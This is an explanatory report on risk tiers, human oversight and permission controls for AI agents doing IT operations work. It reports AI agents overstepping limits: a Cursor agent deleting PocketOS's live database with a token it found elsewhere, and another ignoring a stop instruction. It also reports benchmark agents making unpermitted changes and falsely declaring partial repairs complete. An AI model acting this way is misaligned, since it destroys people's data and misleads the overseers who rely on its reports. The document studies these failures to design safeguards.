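Dayos keeps its agent away from releases to live systems, but its tiers don't mention test systems, where the same mistake would usually do much less harm. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes tiers that vary with the environment. They are for agents that manage Kubernetes, which runs applications across many servers. Engineers write and try out changes in development, rehearse them in staging (usually a close copy of the live system), and release them to production (the live system).

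| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (suggest a change or do a trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the suggested change before it takes effect |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Agent notifies people | Needs approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Barred |

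An engineer using this scheme can let an agent experiment freely in development and learn something about its reliability before it touches live systems. In production, the agent can always propose changes that it isn't allowed to make itself. Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, has not measured how well the scheme works.

The scheme treats all reading as equally safe, but IMDA counts access to sensitive data as a risk factor. Logs from a live system can contain customers' names or passwords. Development systems can also hold sensitive data if engineers have copied real customer records into them. The company should check for such records before it gives an agent more freedom there.

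Varying the risk tier by environment helps much less on the service desk. An employee's account normally exists only in production, so nobody can test her password reset in staging first. The company has to sort service desk actions into tiers by some other criterion.

### Microsoft's rules for employees' agents

Microsoft classifies agents mainly by what their builders can make them do. Its *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company's internal IT organisation governs agents that employees across the company create. The rules depend on which tool an employee uses to build the agent, how many people can use the agent and where the agent gets its information.

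At Microsoft, employees without technical skills can use simple builders to create agents that only find and present information. These agents need no review. They can see only what their creator can see, so Microsoft relies on its existing document controls to prevent leaks. Agents that write data or take actions need more scrutiny. Before an employee can publish a custom agent of this kind in the company's catalogue, the agent must pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, plus a review specific to its environment.

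This approach saves a lot of work because, before anyone fills in a form, the choice of builder has already limited what the agent can do. But it is crude, since two agents from the same advanced builder may get the same reviews even if one updates a lunch menu and the other changes server settings. An IT department could use Microsoft's method to decide which agents need a closer look, and then score each of those agents' actions.

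Where an agent is used can also affect what review it needs. Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent answers questions about IT support, personnel matters and office facilities. Because it can reach sensitive personal information, European works councils, which represent employees, had to review it as well.

Microsoft also has rules to keep its inventory of agents current. It deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, and teams that own shared agents must keep confirming that they are responsible for them. Professional developers must register each new agent and are expected to meet all policies within 14 days. Microsoft reports that agents mostly fall out of compliance when it introduces new policies or metrics. This is Microsoft's account of its own practice. The company sells the tools involved and gives no figures for errors or incidents.

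### Six actions scored two ways

Once a company has chosen its factors, it still has to turn several scores into one tier. The example below is illustrative, and every number in it is invented. It scores six actions from 1 to 3 on severity, reversibility and scope of impact, as if nobody were checking the agent:

- **Severity:** 1 is an inconvenience, 2 is lost work or a breach of confidence inside the company, and 3 is serious harm to the business or to people.
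- **Reversibility:** 1 means that an engineer can undo the consequences within minutes, 2 means only slowly or in part, and 3 means not at all.
- **Scope of impact:** 1 is one person or machine, 2 is a team or department, and 3 is the whole company or its customers.

Under the highest-score rule, a top score of 1 puts an action in the low tier, 2 in the medium tier and 3 in the high tier. Under the average rule, an average below 1.5 is low, 1.5 to just under 2.5 is medium, and 2.5 or above is high.

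| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Scope | Tier by highest score | Average | Tier by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a new password to the employee's registered phone | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low | 1.00 | Low |
| Restart a reporting server that one team uses | 1 | 1 | 2 | Medium | 1.33 | Low |
| Install a system update on one employee's laptop | 2 | 2 | 1 | Medium | 1.67 | Medium |
| Change the browser's start page on every laptop | 1 | 1 | 3 | High | 1.67 | Medium |
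| Give an employee access to one department's salary records | 2 | 3 | 2 | High | 2.33 | Medium |
| Delete the live customer database | 3 | 3 | 3 | High | 3.00 | High |

Three of the six actions change tier. The highest-score rule puts three actions in the high tier, and the average puts only one there.

The salary records are the best argument against averaging the scores. If the agent gives the wrong employee access, she can read her colleagues' salaries, and that disclosure can't be undone. Averaging lets the lower scores for severity and scope offset the score for irreversibility, although neither makes the disclosure easier to undo. The average is also sensitive to small disagreements between scorers. If a second scorer rated the severity as 3, the average would rise to 2.67 and the action would move into the high tier.

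Averaging gets worse as a company adds factors. With twelve factors, an action that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on everything else has a low average of 1.17. Liu and colleagues use the highest score so that a serious risk is not "averaged away". They also calculate an average, which they say helps to separate the low tier from the medium one. But under their published rules the average can't change the result, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2, and a 2 already puts the agent in the medium tier.

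The highest-score rule has the opposite fault of rating some trivial actions too high. It puts setting a new start page in the same tier as deleting the customer database, because both affect the whole company. If too many trivial actions end up in the high tier, staff will have less time for the dangerous ones. Each extra factor makes this more likely, so a company that uses the rule should keep its list of factors short.

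On balance, the highest score is the safer default. The person responsible can then move the start page down a tier and record the reason, so that everyone can see and challenge the exception. Averaging the scores hides the same kind of judgment in every action's tier.

None of the three scores covers likelihood. A company that has just bought an agent rarely knows how often it goes wrong, and a guess could easily put a dangerous action in too low a tier. Testing can replace some of the guesswork. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that IMDA and its partners released a starter kit in October 2026 that checks, among other things, whether an agent kept to its permissions.

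### Owners and reasons

The person in charge of the affected system should own each rating, so the head of payroll should own the rating for salary records. That person has more reason to be careful than the team that runs the agent, which wants tickets closed quickly and usually has fewer approvals to wait for when the tier is lower. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for measuring the risk of agents, has the head of the business line assign the impact score and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign it.

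IMDA describes a similar division of work at PwC Singapore for agents that draft internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for how PwC uses the agents, a technology risk team advises on controls, and another team builds and monitors the software. IMDA also says that a company can tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A risk rating, however, must be tied to a person, because somebody has to be able to explain the decision after an incident.

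The written record can be short. For the salary records, it might include the three scores, the high tier, the name of the head of payroll and a reason such as "withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already read". It should also include what would trigger a new rating, such as the agent gaining the ability to export files.

Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. Koumpan and Dimpi propose quarterly reviews that can also adjust how much autonomy an agent has. Dayos plans to reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve.

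A good track record can justify some of these changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents earn more autonomy by proving reliable. However, reliability affects only the likelihood of a mistake. An agent that has handled 500 requests for salary records correctly is probably less likely to get the next one wrong, but a mistake would still show salaries to the wrong employee.

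## Choosing the oversight for each tier

After sorting actions into tiers, the company has to decide what people must do about those in each tier. It has five main options.

| Form of oversight | How it works | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | The agent proposes each step and waits | Any wrong step that the reviewer recognises | Harm from several steps that each look fine |
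| Approval at set points | The agent works alone until it reaches an action on a list, then waits | Wrong actions on the list | Wrong actions that nobody thought to list |
| Live supervision | The agent acts while a person watches and can stop it | The rest of a bad sequence | The first bad action |
| After-the-fact audit | The agent acts alone, and people later check all or some of its actions | Repeats of an error | The error itself |
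| Prohibition | The agent cannot take the action | Every error the agent could make with it | Errors by the person who does the work instead |

Both kinds of approval are prior approval, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". They call live supervision having a human "on the loop".

Approving every step can work for a short job but becomes impractical for longer ones. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in running applications, and the agents took 68 steps on average. An engineer who spent a minute on each step would need more than the full hour. She might also miss dangerous combinations of steps, such as reading a confidential log and then searching the web.

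Requiring approval only at set points takes less staff time. IMDA suggests four kinds of trigger for approval: high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, and anything else an individual user wants to approve.

The company also has to decide how long an approval lasts. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. An engineer's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a typed command can be permanent for that command or project. Permanent permission is convenient but riskier, because a later command may fit the approved pattern but also do something extra, such as writing a file. Tencent's software therefore requires fresh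 approval when a command looks suspicious, even if it fits an approved pattern.

If no approver can be reached, IMDA advises blocking the action. This is sensible for a firewall change that can wait until morning. During an outage, blocking the action could keep the service down, so a company that relies on prior approval needs an approver on call.

Live supervision only works if the agent is slow enough for a person to intervene. The agents that Fu and colleagues tested made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes, and most of their other correct changes followed almost immediately. An engineer could have read the diagnosis in those first few minutes but could hardly have stepped in between one change and the next. Live supervision is better suited to work that the company can deliberately slow down, such as an update that reaches 50 laptops and then pauses before reaching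 the next 500.

Auditing a small sample takes little work, but it can miss errors for weeks. Suppose an agent resets 1,000 passwords a week and gets five of them wrong (both numbers are illustrative). An auditor who checks a random tenth of the resets has only a 41% chance of finding any of the errors. That may be acceptable if a wrong reset just annoys an employee, but not if it gives an attacker access to an account.

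The strictest option is to prohibit the agent from making a change, as Dayos does for its top tier. The agent can still draft the change for an engineer to carry out.

### The levels-of-autonomy scale

Guidance on agents often describes oversight as a level of autonomy. IMDA and Liu and colleagues both draw on a scale from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The idea is much older than AI agents. Liu and colleagues trace it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely, and the car industry has a similar scale for self-driving.

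The Knight scale has five levels, named after the user's role. The examples below are invented.

| Level | User's role | What happens when a website slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer investigates and has the agent summarise a log |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks her which kind of repair she prefers |
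| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses a repair and asks her only to confirm the restart |
| 5 | Observer | The agent restarts the server, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

IMDA leaves out the consultant and uses the other four roles.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, since the same agent could work at any of the five. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in sealed-off environments and for tasks so complex that human involvement would make the result worse. At level 4, they worry that users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent may not identify which actions are serious enough to need approval. The second worry is a good reason for the company to write the list of set points itself.

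The scale is useful shorthand, but it doesn't settle what oversight an IT agent needs, because it describes the role of the user, meaning whoever makes the request. On a service desk, that could be an employee who forgot her password or an attacker impersonating her. An agent that asks this person to confirm each step would look closely supervised on the scale even if nobody in the IT department ever saw the ticket. A company should therefore read "user" as "the person responsible for the system".

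Level 5 also covers both an engineer who watches the agent live and one who reads its log a week later, although only the first can stop a bad sequence of actions partway through. The scale has no level for actions the agent must never take.

### When prior approval pays

A company pays for prior approval every time, but benefits only when the action was wrong and the reviewer notices. Approval is worth its cost when

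p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Without a review, the average loss per action is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still loses an average of (1 − d) × p × L to errors the reviewer misses. The review therefore saves p × d × L and costs c.

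Two illustrative cases give opposite answers. All the inputs are invented.

| | Password reset | Firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong (p) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance the reviewer catches it (d) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss (L) | $200 | $50,000 |
| Average saving per review (p × d × L) | $0.80 | $600 |
| Cost of review and delay (c) | $4 | $40 |
| Better choice | Audit later | Require approval |

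A company will rarely know these numbers well, so it should work out how wrong they would have to be to change the answer. Reviewing password resets would save money only if the average loss from a wrong one exceeded $1,000. Reviewing firewall changes would stop saving money if fewer than about one in 750 were wrong. Both conclusions can therefore hold even if the estimates are fairly far off.

Delay can cost more than the reviewer's time. If an outage costs $500 a minute and a firewall change would end it, a ten-minute wait for approval adds $5,000 to c. Requiring approval would then be worthwhile only if more than about 17% of such changes were wrong. An error rate that high is possible, because an agent is more likely to be wrong during an unfamiliar outage than during routine work.

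Averages can also make reviewers look more useful than they are. Suppose nine in ten firewall errors cost $1,000 and the tenth costs $491,000, which still averages $50,000. If the reviewer catches 65% of the cheap errors but only 15% of the expensive ones, her overall catch rate is still 60%. But a review now saves $159 on average instead of $600, because most of the errors she catches are cheap. Approval still pays in this example, but if c were higher, the company could require approval when it isn't worth the cost.

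The catch rate also tends to fall as requests pile up. That is another reason not to use up reviewers' attention on password resets.

### Rare, very large losses

The $200 loss figure for a wrong password reset leaves out cases like Clorox's, where the company claims $380 million. A $4 review that catches 80% of wrong resets would pay for itself if more than one reset in 76 million would otherwise cause a loss that large. No company could tell whether its own rate is above or below that, so companies can't use the rule to decide whether to require the review.

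A reviewer might also believe the story that fooled the agent. Sending new passwords only to registered phones, as suggested earlier, would do more than a review to make the $200 estimate believable.

The rule has a worse problem with losses that a company could not survive. Suppose that deleting the live customer database by mistake would cost $100 million and bankrupt the company. The agent makes this mistake once in 10 million actions, and a reviewer would catch it nine times out of ten. Reviewing an action would save $9 on average but cost $40, so under the rule the agent would work unreviewed. Comparing averages makes sense when a company can absorb a loss and make it up elsewhere, which a bankrupt company cannot do.

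Approval may not be enough here either, since one such mistake in ten would still get past the reviewer. A company should therefore set a ceiling on the damage an agent could cause, say $1 million. If an action could exceed the ceiling, the company bars it or reduces the possible loss. Below the ceiling, it can use the cost rule.

Barring an agent from rare actions usually adds little work. If the company deletes a live database twice a year, an engineer can do it by hand. She could also make a mistake, but with so few deletions she has time to ask a colleague to check each one.

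For the six actions scored earlier, this approach might produce the scheme below. It has four tiers because the old high tier combined actions that need approval with one the agent should never take.

| Tier | Oversight | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | After-the-fact audit of a sample | Send a new password to the employee's registered phone |
| Medium | Live supervision by someone who can stop the agent | Restart one team's reporting server; update one laptop; change every laptop's start page, in batches |
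| High | Prior approval by the system's owner | Give an employee access to salary records |
| Barred | An engineer does the work | Delete the live customer database |

The start page is in the medium tier because of the recorded exception suggested earlier. Making the change in batches makes supervision practical, since an engineer who sees a bad page on the first 50 laptops can stop the change from reaching the rest.

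### What tests of agents show

A company with a new agent has little basis for estimating p. Public tests show how agents fail, but they don't provide a value for p.

*Incident-Arena*, published in October 2026, is one of the more realistic tests. Fu and colleagues ran three applications: an online-shop system, a business-management package and a chat service they built to resemble Slack. They broke the applications in 20 ways while simulated users kept sending requests. Each agent could read logs and measurements but had limited permission to make changes.

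A repair passed only if the service worked properly under continuing traffic after the agent stopped. It also had to survive a restart of the affected service or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. Protected data had to be intact, and the agent had to have changed only what the task allowed.

Across 3,000 trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest pass rate, 64.3%, in its best setting. Averaged over all their settings, the ten models scored between 26% and 59%. For the eight models that offered the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance. The average cost of a trial more than doubled.

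The failures matter more for oversight than the scores do. Fu and colleagues counted 448 failed trials in which the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit. An attentive approver might have stopped many of those. But there were also 756 in which the agent declared the job finished while the service was still performing badly, and 782 in which the repair did not last. (Some trials had more than one of these problems.)

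Requiring approval before the agent acts would do little about the last two groups. In 1,638 trials the agent made every change in the reference solution, so a competent reviewer would probably have approved those changes. Yet 41% of these trials failed. Often the agent stopped before the system had recovered, or left damage from the original fault in place. In others, it made the right repair and then spoiled it with a further change.

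A company that relies on prior approval should therefore add a second checkpoint before the agent closes an incident, where a person or a separate program confirms that the service has recovered. The agent's own report is poor evidence of recovery. In 595 trials on tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair, and in 549 of those trials they declared the work complete.

AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym also have agents repair running systems, but Fu and colleagues explain that these older tests have looser standards than their own.

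| Test | Repair tasks or scenarios | When a repair passes |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Some of its 48 | Every service is up afterwards |
| ITBench | Some of its 42 on system reliability | The alert clears |
| SREGym | Some of its 90 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy again |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | The service works under traffic, the repair lasts and the agent stayed within its limits |

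An agent could meet the first two standards with a repair that fails an hour later, so scores from different tests can't be compared.

Fu and colleagues also cite several other 2026 results:

- On ITBench-AA, where agents only have to identify the cause of a failure from recorded data, leading models scored below 50% when Artificial Analysis and IBM Research announced the test. Newer models may have passed that mark.
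- In R2Act, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair.
- In DBA-Bench, human database administrators repaired 93.4% of scenarios safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.
- In a study of vague instructions for infrastructure work, coding agents overstepped their limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

R2Act's result is a warning against approving a repair just because the diagnosis is right.

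A company can't simply use any of these failure rates as its own p. Fu and colleagues chose 20 difficult tasks, ran 13 of them on one application, and acknowledge wide margins of error. A company's ordinary incidents may be much easier than these tasks, and password resets certainly should be.

The company can test the agent on its own work instead. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which starts by running the agent without help. If its success rate falls short of a target, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, with involvement increasing until the agent reaches the target. This shows the least human involvement the agent needs. It can take up to five rounds, though a company can save time by starting at the level it expects to need. The method's main weakness for IT work is that a success rate gives a deleted database the same weight as a slow restart.

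### Relaxing oversight on evidence

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for granting agents autonomy once they have proved reliable. A simple formula gives the minimum proof needed. If an agent fails with probability q on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After n independent runs without a failure, a company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

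If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that fails once in every 100 runs on average would still complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20. One failure in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

In the illustrative firewall case, requiring approval is worthwhile until fewer than one change in 750 is wrong. To show that the error rate is that low, the company would need about 2,250 changes with no errors. But reviewers in this example notice only 60% of errors, so some changes that appear clean may be wrong. Allowing for this raises the requirement to 3,750 changes, which would take about a year and a half at ten changes per working day.

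Reducing the possible loss is often quicker than collecting proof that the agent is reliable. Suppose the company limits the agent to one branch office's firewall, where a mistake costs $2,000. After 300 changes without a mistake, reviewing a change would save at most about $20 on average and cost $40. The company could then drop prior approval for that office and keep it everywhere else.

The runs must also resemble the work that the agent will do alone. Three hundred resets for honest employees don't test how the agent would handle a reset request from a thief. Repeating the same easy ticket 300 times also doesn't count as 300 independent runs.

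The company should relax oversight for one action at a time, and check a large share of the agent's work at first. If reviewers have approved 600 restarts of a reporting server without finding an error, that is evidence about restarting that server, not a reason to let the agent install updates.

### Resetting the count and restoring oversight

A record of clean runs applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and environment that produced it. For the same reason, the autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues, in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, would lapse if the developer changed the agent's specifications or moved it to a new environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for example, would make the certificate lapse. Minor updates would qualify for a faster renewal.

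There is good evidence for resetting the count when the model changes. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra often ran out of time, while Claude Opus 5 more often changed things it should not have. A company that replaced the first with the second would need to watch for a different problem, even if its overall success rate stayed the same. (The two models also ran in different agent software, which may explain some of the difference.)

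Under strict resets, an action that needs a year and a half of clean runs will never leave prior approval if the company replaces its model every six months. Replaying old tickets on the new model in a test environment can provide some evidence quickly, but it won't show how the model handles problems that those tickets didn't contain. Permanent prior approval may be right for actions that could cause large losses.

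The company should decide in advance which events will lead it to restore oversight. IMDA recommends automatic alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access and repeated failures to use a tool. The company should restore prior approval at once if the agent tries to reach a system outside its limits or makes an error that causes serious harm, however good its record was before.

Minor errors need a threshold, because even a good agent will make some. Suppose a company believes its agent gets 0.5% of password resets wrong. An audit of 200 resets should then find about one error. If it finds four, the true rate may be higher, because a 0.5% rate would produce four or more errors in only about 2% of such audits. The company should then require approval again until someone has found the cause.

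One named person should be able to tighten oversight immediately, without the agreement of the team that runs the agent. The team can argue for relaxing it again later.

### How Thoughtworks withdrew people from its operations work

The technology consultancy Thoughtworks describes moving from AI suggestions to what it calls "no-human operations" in four stages over about two years.

| Stage | Start | What the AI does | What people do |
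|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2024 | Suggests a reply to every ticket, based on written procedures or past tickets | Handle every ticket and make every decision |
| 2 | Third quarter of 2025 | Responds first to low-risk, predictable requests | Review its work and step in when its confidence is low |
| 3 | Early 2026 | Plans repairs, writes changes, tests them in a sandbox and closes tickets | Oversee the workflow and its results |
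| 4 | Early autumn 2026 | Sorts every request with a specialised "decision model", then repairs the problem or passes it on | Observe or help, with no routine part in individual tasks |

Decision models classify and choose instead of writing open-ended text, which makes them much cheaper to run than ordinary language models. In September 2026, Thoughtworks decided to move all its triage agents to decision models, covering infrastructure requests, alerts, data problems, change requests and users' questions.

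Thoughtworks reports that in stage 2 it became unclear whether reviewers were still checking the AI's output or simply approving it. In stage 4, it says, the main difficulty is deciding when the system needs a person. It also says that risk now concentrates in the software that sorts requests and governs the agents, because an error there can affect every kind of request.

However, the account gives no error rates, outages or reopened tickets for any stage. It doesn't say how many clean runs Thoughtworks required before it reduced human involvement, or whether anything would make it increase that involvement again. It mostly attributes each step to models becoming more capable or cheaper. Such improvements are reasons to try a new arrangement in a test environment, but they don't show that the previous one worked well enough to need fewer people.

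Stage 2 also relied on the agent's confidence to decide when a person should step in. This can catch cases where the agent is unsure but misses confident mistakes, such as the partial repairs that agents declared complete in *Incident-Arena*. By the rule above, replacing the triage models in September should have reset the count, just as people were withdrawing from individual tasks.

Thoughtworks has a commercial interest in its account, since it builds agents for operations work and urges IT leaders to "build or buy" software to control such agents. The account is good evidence that a company can remove people from routine IT tasks this quickly, but another company would need the error rates missing from it before following the same timetable.

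## Enforcing the limits through permissions and system checks

An agent can delete a live database if its permissions allow it, even if the company has decided that it must never do so. Putting the rule in the agent's prompt, its written instructions, makes a deletion less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model may misjudge whether the rule applies, and tickets, error messages and files also influence what it does next. IMDA therefore advises companies to block a forbidden tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it. A system can also apply the same rule to all users, even though their prompts tend to differ.

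### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

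The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to Railway's systems, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live storage. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the database and the backups that PocketOS could see were gone.

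Both PocketOS and Cursor had given the agent written rules against this kind of action. One rule that it quoted afterwards prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The rule doesn't mention storage. A human engineer would have understood that it also applied to deleting a database, but a company can't count on a model to infer that.

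Much of the press coverage concerned the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model asked about a past action simply writes a plausible answer. IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model writes out while working may not accurately explain its actions.

Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. He also explains that Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that customers made on its website, but carried out deletions sent by a program immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window didn't cover deletions by programs.

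Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost because many repeat Crane's first post. He wrote it more than 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and everything newer seemed lost. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane posted the next day that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and "got our data restored within 30 minutes". Cooper confirmed this. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The three-month loss was therefore temporary. The word "all" is Railway's, but Crane's later statement mentions no gap.

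Even so, on the Saturday, rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### Identities and permissions

Railway's system authenticated the token, meaning it checked that the token was genuine, but it didn't check whether anyone had authorised the agent to delete live storage as part of this task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should check authorisation every time an agent calls a tool, because holding a credential doesn't prove that anyone approved a particular action.

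To make that check, the system must identify the agent making the request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to any agent missing from the company's register.

The system also has to check the permissions of the person the agent is acting for. The guidance describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. When someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs, it does both, because its own permissions allow them. A system that also checked the employee's permissions would have blocked the request to clear the logs. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than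 they have themselves.

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. PocketOS's token only needed to manage domains. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens like this. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. They may both be right, because the tokens Abdelwahab lists, apart from a type meant for outside apps, limit where a program can act, and he doesn't mention any limit on what it can do there. A token for the live project might still have been able to delete that project's storage. A company should restrict both the systems an agent can reach and the operations it can perform on them.

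Permissions can also limit amounts. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists which employees' records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Special hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers, so it can't leak them.

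Credentials should expire when the job is done, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. PocketOS's token was still usable and stored in a file when the agent searched for one. An agent should also never be able to change its own permissions.

There is no settled standard for any of this yet. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) as a concept paper in February, and it drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as open for comments. IMDA notes that existing identity systems work poorly when one agent serves several people with different rights, or when it starts other agents. Until those systems improve, it is simpler to give each agent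 one narrow job.

### One request, from proposal to log

In a hypothetical example, the handheld scanners in a company's warehouse can't reach a new stock server, and an agent picks up the ticket. The fix requires a new firewall rule. The company places such changes in its high tier, so a person must approve it.

The agent signs in under its own identity. If it used an engineer's account, the log would record the agent's actions under her name, and nobody could cut off the agent's access without locking her out too.

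The system gives the agent a credential that lets it read the firewall's settings and the server's logs for one hour. If the credential were permanent, anyone who found a copy next year could still use it.

The agent finds the blocked connection and submits a proposal in a fixed format, specifying which devices may connect to which server and how. It can't make the change itself, because only a separate program, the executor, has permission to alter the firewall. If the agent had that permission too, it could skip all the remaining checks. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar split between "Reader" and "Actuator" roles.

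Next, the system looks up the proposal's tier in a list that the agent can't edit, and uses the company's inventory to check whether the firewall is live. Otherwise, an agent that mistook the live firewall for a test one would get the light oversight meant for test systems. The system repeats these checks for every request, because if it checked only when the agent started work, the agent could go on using a permission that the company had since withdrawn.

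The system then does a dry run, which works out the effects of a change without making it. Here it shows that the agent's rule covers too many addresses and would also let the scanners reach the payroll server. The agent narrows the rule and submits it again. Without the dry run, the approver would have only the agent's description of the change. Railway offers something similar in its "staged changes", which a customer can review as a list before any take effect. A dry run can still miss problems that appear only under real traffic.

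The network manager receives the request on her phone, which the agent can't use, so the agent can't approve its own proposals. The system also limits the agent to five proposals an hour so that it can't flood her with requests if it gets stuck in a loop. Rate limits matter even more for actions that need no approval. An agent limited to 20 password resets an hour can get at most 20 wrong between hourly checks.

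After she approves, the executor saves the old settings and applies the rule. If it didn't save them, an engineer would have to reconstruct them from memory during an outage.

Finally, a separate program tests whether the scanners can reach the server and whether other connections still work. If the test fails, the executor restores the old settings. The system records the agent, the ticket, the exact rule, the approver and the result in a log that the agent can't write to, so that people can rely on the log after an incident.

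The automated checks might add a few seconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the manager. But a product that a company buys may not include the whole chain. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let people contest it afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out this firewall change.

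### Why an approval covers one action and then expires

The network manager approved one rule for one server. If she had approved "fix the scanners' connection" instead, her approval would also have covered the agent's first rule, which exposed the payroll server. The system can prevent this by computing a fingerprint of the request, a short code that changes if even one character is altered. The executor recomputes the code before acting and refuses if the two don't match.

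The approval should also work only once. Suppose an agent has approval to add 50 gigabytes to a disk, gets no reply because of a network fault, and tries four more times. If all five attempts succeed, the company pays for 250 gigabytes.

An approval for an exact action can still become dangerous if it goes unused for too long. Within a month, the company may have retired the stock server and given its address to the payroll server. The same firewall rule would then open access to the payroll server.

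How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the affected system changes. Thirty minutes might be enough for the firewall. If the change has to wait until night, an automated check can repeat the dry run just before the change and ask for approval again if the result is different. A single exact approval can also cover many machines. For example, a manager can approve an update for a list of 50 named laptops in one action, provided the agent can't add to the list.

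### Backups and stopping the agent

Some mistakes will get through, so the company needs backups that the agent's credentials can't reach. Crane says Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one command deleted both. The off-site copies survived.

A company that backs up its data daily can lose up to a day's work. It should practise restoring its backups, since it otherwise won't know whether they work or how long recovery takes. Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover his data, although the recovery took half an hour once Railway's chief executive got involved.

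The company also needs a way to stop an agent without relying on its cooperation. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug. A reliable stop withdraws the agent's credentials, cancels its waiting jobs and does the same for any agents it has started. The executor should finish or reverse any change already under way, because a half-changed firewall can be worse than either the old or the new settings.

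### Which checks would have protected PocketOS

The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Check | Effect on the deletion | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can read only its own staging credentials | Prevents it, because the agent never finds the token | Some setup, plus a pause whenever the agent needs more access |
| Token can only manage domains | Prevents it | Minutes, once per token |
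| Token expires after the domain work | Prevents it if the token has expired by then | Seconds per task, once automated |
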